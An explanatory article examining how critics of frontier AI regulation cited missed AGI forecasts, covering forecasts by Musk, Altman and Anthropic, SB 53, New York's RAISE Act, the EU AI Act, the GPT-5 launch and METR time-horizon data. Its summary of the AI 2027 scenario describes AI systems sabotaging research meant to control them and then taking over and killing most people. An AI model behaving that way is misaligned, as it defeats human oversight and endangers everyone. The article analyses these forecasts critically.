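# Use of missed AGI dates by opponents of AI regulation

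## The AGI forecasts and the rules at stake

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no settled test for it, but company heads, researchers and forecasters have predicted when it will arrive, and several of their dates fell between 2025 and 2027. In roughly the same years, the European Union, California and New York adopted laws on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2025, opponents of such laws, including White House advisers, industry groups and commentators, have argued that the dates were wrong, so the danger was exaggerated and the rules are alarmist. Judging that argument requires knowing exactly what the forecasters said and what the laws require.

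### What counts as AGI

Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, traces the term "AGI" to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". The researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised it in the early 2000s. Voss says their test for AGI is the ability to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instead defines AGI in its charter as an autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

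A machine can pass one of those tests and fail the other. A system might do most paid work better than the people who now do it, but be unable to pick up an unfamiliar card game from watching a few hands. It would be AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under Voss's test, because any competent adult can learn the game. Two people could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether a forecaster had missed a date.

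OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI. VentureBeat (2025) quoted the company's wording as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". TIME reported that an undisclosed agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, defines AGI as a system capable of generating the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion at the time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

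Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, dislikes the term "AGI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. A single brilliant but slow system would meet most of the other definitions but not this one.

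### Who named which date

Elon Musk gave the clearest date. In March 2024, according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024), he wrote that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported that a month later he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that he expected AI to surpass any single human "probably around the end of next year". He gave no percentage, but "probably" should mean a chance above 50%. Musk's forecast for 2025 was wrong, unless "smarter" only means better at exams. Even people who expect AGI soon did not claim that it had arrived by the end of that year. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Amodei thought powerful AI might come within one to two years.

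Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a less clear case. In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This is a claim about know-how and gives no year for AGI, as VentureBeat pointed out at the time. In the next sentence, he wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", agents being programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. How far agents changed the output of companies in 2025 is open to argument, but if they fell short, the failed forecast would be about agents rather than AGI.

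Altman did name dates for AGI elsewhere. He told Bloomberg, in an interview that TIME quoted, that AGI "will probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Goldman also reports, in paraphrase, that he told a Y Combinator programme in late 2024 that AGI might come in 2025. That date has passed, though "might" makes it a weak prediction. None of this was a warning of imminent catastrophe. In December 2024 Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less".

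Amodei's forecast became more definite when Anthropic summarized it. In his October 2024 essay, he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and, in the same sentence, that it could take much longer. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House, in a submission on the administration's planned AI strategy, that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The summary on Anthropic's website dropped the "could": "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which gives only an earliest date. Critics who quote the summary and defenders who quote the essay are therefore both quoting the company fairly. The submission also set a slightly lower bar for powerful AI than the essay did, since the systems only have to match Nobel Prize winners and the list of properties no longer includes the millions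 of fast copies.

Anthropic also used its date to argue for policy, so the link between dates and policy did not originate with opponents of regulation. In its submission, the company follows the forecast directly with a call for "ambitious policy responses", including federal testing of models for national security risks and tighter export controls on chips.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also argued in June 2024 that AGI could arrive by 2027. Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) attacked that claim as too bullish in *AI Timelines and National Security*. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in April 2025 that AGI would come "within three to five years", according to Goldman. These forecasts were never the consensus of the field. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that TIME cited, respondents collectively put the chance that AI could outperform humans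 on most tasks by 2027 at 10%. Kannegieter cites survey results in which researchers gave AI research a 50% chance of being automated by 2060.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The most elaborate forecast, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. It describes the next few years as if they had already happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, led the work at the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it readable.

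Lifland summarised the plot in a 2026 interview on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. AI systems improve through 2025 and 2026, especially at programming, and by early 2026 they speed up progress in AI software by 50%. In early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to fully automating programming, and China steals its model. Each version of the AI is then better at building the next, and in about a year the technology advances from automated programming to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control. A committee of officials and company representatives votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

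From there the story has two endings. If the committee keeps racing, the AI takes over the economy and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it slows down, the company switches to a safer design and humanity survives, with a good deal of luck. The team thought the first ending was more likely. Lifland gave several reasons for writing the second, including a worry that a single ending would make readers think the team was more confident than it was.

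Lifland said that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the large points, such as when the rapid take-off comes and whether the AI turns out to have goals of its own. But a concrete story also has to give the AI some particular goal, and he recalled putting the chance of the one they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, and the overall pace of events is a fairer test. Lifland also conceded that wild details make the scenario easier for critics to attack.

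Kokotajlo's median forecast slipped from 2027 to 2028 between the start of the project and its publication. Alexander said so at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and added that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures they imagined would go more slowly.

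The median is the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The most likely year is the single year with the highest probability, and it can come well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 46% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived is 25% by the end of 2027, 42% by the end of 2028 and 54% by the end of 2029, so the median is 2029. This person can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 75% chance that it will end without AGI.

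Kokotajlo was in a milder version of that position. His median was 2028, so he gave less than even odds to a take-off by the end of 2027. The team disclosed this on the day of publication, but few people learn a forecast from its caveats, and a scenario called *AI 2027* was always going to be remembered as a prediction for 2027. The team is responsible for choosing that name. Still, *AI 2027* cannot yet have missed its date, because 2027 has not begun. The team has revised the forecast, first pushing it to later years and then, in April 2026, moving it about a year and a half earlier.

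Much of the case for such early years rests on a trend in the length of tasks AI can handle. Lifland recalled that when the project began, Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was already very good at most things except work that takes many steps over a long time, so the main job left was to train it for that. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this ability with a time horizon. Its researchers collect tasks, most of them in software, and record how long skilled people take to do each one. They then have a model try the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and does better on shorter ones. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs.

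METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Seven doublings turn one hour into 128 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. They would take just over four years at seven months each, or a little over two years at four months each, so a modest disagreement about the doubling time moves the forecast by nearly two years. No one has settled how long a horizon AGI would need, or whether tidy software tasks represent other intellectual work.

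The claims then sort as follows.

| Status in late 2026 | Who and when | Claim | Stated likelihood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Musk, March and April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025 | "probably" | Morris |
| Passed | Altman, late 2024 | AGI in 2025 | "might" (paraphrase) | Goldman |
| Passed, but not about AGI | Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | "may" | Altman |
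| Still ahead | Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "could" | Anthropic |
| Still ahead | Altman, January 2025 | AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029 | "probably" | TIME |
| Still ahead | Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined by 2029 | "probably" | Inquirer |
| Still ahead | Schmidt, April 2025 | AGI in three to five years | none | Goldman |
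| Since revised, with its year still ahead | Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Take-off most likely in 2027 | 50% by 2028 | Astral Codex Ten |

Only Musk's first forecast was both firmly worded and clearly missed. He made it as a businessman optimistic about the technology, not to support any law.

### What the laws require

The rules that matter most here are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models. All three use computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability, because more operations have tended to produce a more capable model. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by a common estimate.

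| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Developer's yearly revenue | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Size of harm in view | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | As in SB 53 | No figure |
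| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

The harm figures define the risks that a developer has to assess, but they do not determine whether the duties apply. In SB 53, the risks are that a model gives expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

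Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for such risks, acts on the results and protects unreleased models from theft. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report with each new model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger from retaliation and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require developers to get a licence or give the state power to forbid a release.

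New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced most of the bill with text close to California's. The New York law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Amodei, whose company supported both state laws, classes them as transparency legislation, which is a fair description of New York's law as amended.

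EU rules require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold must also test the model against deliberate attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

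None of the three laws makes a duty depend on AGI or on a predicted date for it. Their dates are the usual legal ones, for entry into force, reports and reviews. A model on the scale of GPT-4 already exceeds the European threshold, so the duties apply to existing systems. A critic can fairly answer that the concern about a model escaping its developer's control comes from the same body of thought as *AI 2027*, and that legislators might have felt less hurry without talk of AGI in two years. That is relevant to why the laws passed when they did, but it does not change what triggers their duties.

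In the United States, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A moratorium is a temporary form of preemption, under which Congress would bar states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years.

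## GPT-5 and the claim that AGI fears had been disproved

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. Two days later the White House's adviser on AI announced that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". No predicted date for AGI had passed that week, and even Musk's was still almost five months away. The release was disappointing, but a disappointing release disproves much less than a missed date does.

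### The launch

People had waited a long time for GPT-5. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the project was late because its scale stretched OpenAI's computing capacity. Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, then in April announced a further delay and released o3 and o4-mini instead. These reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, topped the leaderboards.

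Altman did nothing to lower expectations. *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that on the eve of the launch he told journalists that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD level expert in any topic" and called it a "significant step" towards AGI. Asked about scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add data and computing power, he said that they "absolutely" still held. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

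Altman did not tell the journalists that GPT-5 was AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's methods, later wrote in the New York Times that Altman had implied it could be tantamount to AGI. Marcus overstated Altman's claim, but OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as an expert in any topic, so people had reason to expect one.

GPT-5 was a set of models under a single name. A fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model took the hard ones, and a program called a router decided which one handled each request. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*, the fast model replaced GPT-4o, the reasoning model replaced o3, and OpenAI planned to retire the old versions.

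With this design, a faulty router could make GPT-5 seem less capable than it was, because it might send a hard question to the fast model. On the first day, the router failed for several hours. Altman acknowledged the failure the next day and wrote that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also promised to double the usage limits for Plus subscribers and let them keep using GPT-4o.

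Much of the anger was unrelated to the model's intelligence. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By that Sunday, Altman had confirmed GPT-4o's return and raised paying users' limit on reasoning requests to 3,000 a week. He later conceded that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

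The test results were also mildly disappointing. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published by the weekly AI newsletter Transformer the day after the launch, reported that GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on several coding benchmarks and barely beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on another. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard, GPT-5 scored 9.9%, compared with 16% for Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, declared a plateau, and Marcus saw "a point of diminishing returns".

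### What David Sacks claimed

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, published his post on X on Saturday 9 August, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it in full on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *David Sacks is correct*. He added that he was "quite pleased with GPT-5" but that the model counted against the extreme scenarios, including utopian ones.

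Sacks attributed to "Doomers" the prediction that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He wrote that the opposite was happening. The leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", and the companies kept leapfrogging one another, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He did not name GPT-5, any forecaster or any law.

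That last inference is sound. If one company's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, the others could not have kept overtaking it, so no rapid take-off was under way in August 2025. But *AI 2027* does not describe one by that date either. In its scenario, take-off comes only after two years of steady commercial improvement.

The observation is still some evidence against a take-off. Suppose someone puts the chance of a take-off by the end of 2027 at 30%. She thinks there is a 70% chance of seeing the models this close together in August 2025 if a take-off is coming, and a 90% chance if not. Seeing them this close should lower her estimate from 30% to 25%. For it to fall to almost nothing, she would have to believe that close competition hardly ever comes before a take-off, and Sacks gave no reason to believe that.

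Sacks's argument about dominance is much stronger. People have feared that a single company or AI system would get so far ahead that nobody could check it. Close competition makes this less likely. When several companies are within a few months of each other, rivals can copy a new method before it becomes decisive, and if one system does start to run ahead, people could use others of nearly the same strength against it. Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who argued that many models with similar abilities should produce a balance of power. Axios also took this to be the main point of the post. People who feared a lone superintelligence in one company's data centre had good reason to worry somewhat less that summer.

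The clustering of the leading companies does not show how fast a take-off would be, and in a fast one even a small lead could matter a great deal. Suppose a company is three months ahead when its AI begins to do research ten times faster than people did. Before its rivals reach the same point, it makes as much progress as people would have made in two and a half years, and its small lead becomes a large one. In *AI 2027*, the leading company also has a close rival, in China, and the competition makes things worse because neither side dares to slow down. A balance of power between what Srinivasan called "human/AI fusions" also assumes that the human half of each stays in charge.

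Present risk depends on the level of ability the models cluster around. If five companies each had a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, the models' similar scores would not make anyone safer.

Sacks also welcomed open models, which anyone can download and run, because he said they offer "80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost". He mentioned OpenAI's, which had come out in the same week as GPT-5. Transformer reported that before releasing them, OpenAI had trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and had concluded that the release might add "a small amount" of new biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could do. That result was fairly reassuring, and it bears directly on present risk in a way that a comparison of market positions does not.

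Sacks also cited specialisation as evidence, writing that models were developing different strengths in personality, coding and mathematics, "as opposed to one model becoming all-knowing". This counts against the idea that one system will be best at everything. It is weaker evidence against a rapid take-off, which in *AI 2027* starts from an AI that is exceptionally good at programming. A company that specialised in coding would be following that scenario quite closely. GPT-5 was also an attempt to combine these different strengths in one system.

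His remaining claims were about work. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to give them context, prompt them heavily, verify the output and repeat the process before a business got much value from them. He therefore called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, countered with a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which showed a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025 and linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". Neither side had much evidence. The survey figures cover only one month of announced layoffs, and employers may prefer to blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway. Job losses are also separate from the harms that frontier AI rules address, such as a model helping somebody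 attack a power grid.

The post was more careful than its opening line. Sacks wrote that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," and repeated near the end that there was no guarantee the situation would last. He also praised the "strong improvement" in the leading models. Most of his description of the market at the time was accurate. But "were wrong" was premature, because a prediction about what happens after AI automates AI research cannot be disproved before that automation occurs.

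### Krishnan and the meaning of "imminent"

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, made the bolder claim on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the statement on 9 September and answered it at length. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Zvi (2025) noted that Krishnan had promised to explain himself separately and that the only reason given so far was GPT-5.

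Whether Krishnan was right depends on what "imminent" means. Zvi conceded the point if it means within six months, or perhaps a year. That seems correct, because a company on the verge of AGI would probably have had something more impressive to sell. However, OpenAI had an unreleased reasoning model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

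GPT-5 proved very little about whether AGI was imminent, if "imminent" means within a few years. On 31 August Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he still thought things were "pretty well on track" for powerful AI that could be built by the end of 2026. Zvi thought that was far too early. He considered full AGI in 2026 practically impossible and would have bet heavily against 2027, so he and Krishnan had similar views on the nearest dates. They disagreed about whether one product could rule out AGI in the next five or ten years. Even Marcus, who wrote after the launch that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote, told a questioner on X that he could agree to a range of 8 to 15 years.

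AI also exceeded some expectations in the summer of 2025. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey quoted by Zvi, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Someone who lowers the odds of AGI because GPT-5 fell short of expectations ought to raise them for the gold medal, though perhaps not by much, since Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI thought that year's questions were fairly easy. One forecast of fast progress also missed badly. Amodei had said in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but Zvi put the true share at about 40% and called the forecast "definitively false".

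### Was GPT-5 a fair test?

The publication Transformer responded within a day to claims that AI progress had plateaued, and its writer began by retracting his initial description of GPT-5 as "surprisingly incremental". Earlier leaps had come from large increases in computing power. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, had used about 100 times as much computation with each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 did not involve a similar increase, and Altman said that the company had mainly tried to make it useful and affordable.

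If that is right, GPT-5's scores cannot show whether a much larger model would be much better. Some people had misunderstood this in good faith, because the name suggested another hundredfold step and Altman had just told journalists that scaling still worked. Transformer's next issue, *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, blamed OpenAI for the name and suggested that calling o3 "GPT-5" would have avoided both the confusion and the headlines.

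Marcus had a good answer to this defence, which was to ask why a company that had raised tens of billions of dollars on a promise of scaling had not scaled. Altman said OpenAI could have made another giant model but lacked the chips to serve it to everyone who wanted it. Zvi accepted that making models bigger had "lost steam" relative to other methods because of the cost, and that OpenAI's earlier choices had already shown this. GPT-5 is therefore better evidence about the economics of very large models in 2025 than about AI progress as a whole, because developers were also getting gains from training models to reason and letting them spend longer on each problem.

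Zvi had also pointed out in August, in *GPT-5*, that people were comparing the new model with two different predecessors without noticing. GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, then a few months old, and a huge one on the GPT-4 of 2023, but OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, had already delivered most of the improvement over GPT-4. OpenAI had released only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the public got that improvement almost at once, while the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came in stages. Dean Ball, who left the White House that month, thought the advance between April 2024 and April 2025 alone was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and said that people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 were "fooling themselves".

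Zvi called the episode a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1, a good but not leading model, and its seemingly small budget and well-made app persuaded many people that China had caught up. He argued that GPT-5's clumsy launch did the opposite, leading people to underrate a good model. He worried about the effect in Washington, but he did not think GPT-5 had changed Sacks's mind, since the administration had been pursuing the same policies for months.

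Zvi was less fair to Sacks in September, when he listed him among those who claimed that everyone's models were about the same and were not improving. In the post of 9 August, at least, Sacks had written that the models were improving strongly. Zvi himself described a market in which three leading companies take turns at the front and users switch between them, which is close to what Sacks described.

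### What the time horizons show

METR's measurements allow a check on these arguments. At the launch it put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, a record. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, called the model "somewhat above-trend". In January 2026 METR estimated the horizons of 14 models again, using 228 tasks instead of 170. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes these values:

| Model | Released | Time horizon, in minutes | Confidence interval |
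|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |

The horizon grew about sixty-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or almost six doublings, but about five of those had already come with o3. This illustrates Zvi's argument. Someone who had been using o3 since April saw less than one doubling when GPT-5 came out in August, and would see the full increase only by comparing GPT-5 with the first GPT-4.

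The smaller step was also about the size expected from the seven-month doubling time (196 days in the later table), which METR had published before o3 or GPT-5 was released. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, which had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks. Growth at the published rate would have raised that to about 140 minutes, and METR measured 138 for GPT-5. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 56 minutes on the same tasks, the trend reaches only about 100 minutes by August. This fits Barnes's remark that GPT-5 was above the trend.

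Those who hoped for more could point to the faster trend since 2024, in which the horizon on the original tasks had doubled about every 109 days. At that pace, o3's 94 minutes would have grown to about 193 by GPT-5's release. GPT-5 reached only 138 minutes, but the interval around that estimate, 68 to 281 minutes, includes 193.

The intervals are wide enough to make strong claims doubtful. GPT-5's interval runs from two to eight hours in the January table and overlaps with o3's. The new tasks also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. These figures are good evidence that progress did not suddenly stop in August 2025, but they are not enough to determine whether it was speeding up or holding steady.

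A more serious doubt concerns what a horizon measures. On 12 August, three days after Sacks's post, METR's *Research Update* (2025) described a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The AI's code passed the tests those developers had written 38% of the time, roughly what one would expect from a model with a one-hour horizon. The researchers then read 15 of the submissions to see whether a project could accept them as they stood.

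None of the 15 was good enough. Even the four that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these four, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. METR suspected that this helped explain why AI tools had slowed experienced developers down in one of its earlier experiments.

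METR's finding supports Sacks better than anything in his post. He had written that people must check AI output and send it back repeatedly, and METR found this was true of work that an automatic test had marked as correct. METR's time horizons also rely on automatic scoring, so they may overstate how much useful work a model can do alone. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds other differences from real work, all of which METR had listed: the tasks involve no other AI agents to cooperate or compete with, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize a single mistake.

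However, the sample was small, the two projects have unusually high standards, and METR's simple set-up may not have brought out the model's best work. A later, broader METR study gave a less severe result. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real software problems, and found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to criticism, so METR did not treat the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities.

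Automatic tests can overstate a model's horizon without overstating how fast it grows. Suppose a model's horizon for work people would accept is always a quarter of its horizon for work that passes automatic tests. Both horizons then grow equally fast, but the horizon for acceptable work reaches any given length two doublings later, which is 14 months at the seven-month pace. METR thought the neglected parts of the job, such as documentation and code quality, might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point, but it had not measured this. If they were improving more slowly, the delay would lengthen with every new model, and forecasts that extrapolate the test-based horizon would be too early by more than a year or so.

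## How revised forecasts were reported as failed ones

The *AI 2027* team was already moving its dates later when GPT-5 came out, and kept doing so until the end of 2025. In April 2026 it moved them earlier again. None of these changes was a missed date, because 2027 had not begun. Yet the move to later dates was reported as a failed prediction, partly because journalists confused several different numbers and partly because the team had made them easy to confuse.

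### What the team changed in 2025

The team forecasts three milestones. The first, the automated coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is AGI, which the team defines strictly, and the third is superintelligence. In April 2025 the team used a different coding milestone, the "superhuman coder", which is slightly harder to reach than the automated coder.

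*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI going back to 2018. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adds that spring's changes.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
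| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

For AGI, the April 2026 update gives only the size of the shift, about a year and a half for each man, so the last two AGI dates are the January dates moved earlier by that amount. In the comments, a co-author confirmed a reader's understanding that the chance of AGI by July 2029 was roughly 50%.

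Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI moved decades closer before they slipped by a few years. Critics often suspect that the forecast date always stays a few years away, but Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022, when he joined OpenAI. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. The oldest figures are rough, because Lifland inferred some of them from probabilities for other years.

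Kokotajlo's revision in 2025 was still large, moving his median about two and a half years later in nine months. Forecasts of this kind move a little later even without bad news, simply because time passes without AGI. Take the forecaster described earlier, who gives AGI a 5% chance before 2027, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. If 2027 ends without AGI and she learns nothing else, she has to rescale the remaining 75% to 100%. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2029 falls from 54% to 39%, and her median moves from 2029 into the 2030s. But nine months of waiting, with 2027 still ahead, explains very little of Kokotajlo's change.

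FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes two reasons Kokotajlo gave in August 2025 for his later forecast: better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In November he wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Lifland moved his median in July after the team corrected its forecasting model and a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He moved it again in November because of early results from a new forecasting model, which the team published on 31 December. Some of the delay therefore came from the team correcting its own calculations, which is a reason to trust the April 2025 calculations less but does not show that AI progress had slowed.

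### From "postponed" to a cancelled doomsday

Gary Marcus presented the revised forecast as a formal announcement in his blog post *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it came out, wrote that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it would probably not come this decade. He added that Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who had dismissed imminent AGI after GPT-5, had noticed the change and was angry to have been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods".

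Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 on the day of publication and had since moved to about 2030, so "postponed" wrongly suggests that the team had fixed a date and then called it off. Marcus was roughly right that AGI would "probably" not arrive this decade, though "probably" is strong, since a median of 2030 puts the chance close to even. Kokotajlo's revision does not support Marcus's much stronger claim that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", because a forecaster with a median of 2030 still thinks there is a substantial chance of AGI by January 2029.

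Krishnan's anger, if Marcus described it correctly, is easier to defend than Marcus's conclusion. An official who assumed the title was the forecast had been misled about the team's confidence, and the team had kept the title after its lead author's median moved. But Alexander had explained the difference between the title and the forecast on launch day, so an adviser who relied on the scenario could have known about it.

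Newspapers reported the revision in January 2026, after the team's new model appeared. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the Guardian ran a story under almost the same headline. According to the Examiner, the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as its new horizon for superintelligence. The article also mentioned that the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity, so the headline announced a delay to something the team had not forecast.

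Lifland and colleagues objected to the comparison behind these stories. The 2027 figure was the team's most likely year, while the new figures came from running the model once with every uncertain input set to its middle value. That can give a very different answer from the median of many runs. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. A single run with middle values gives two years per stage, or four in total. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is ten years.

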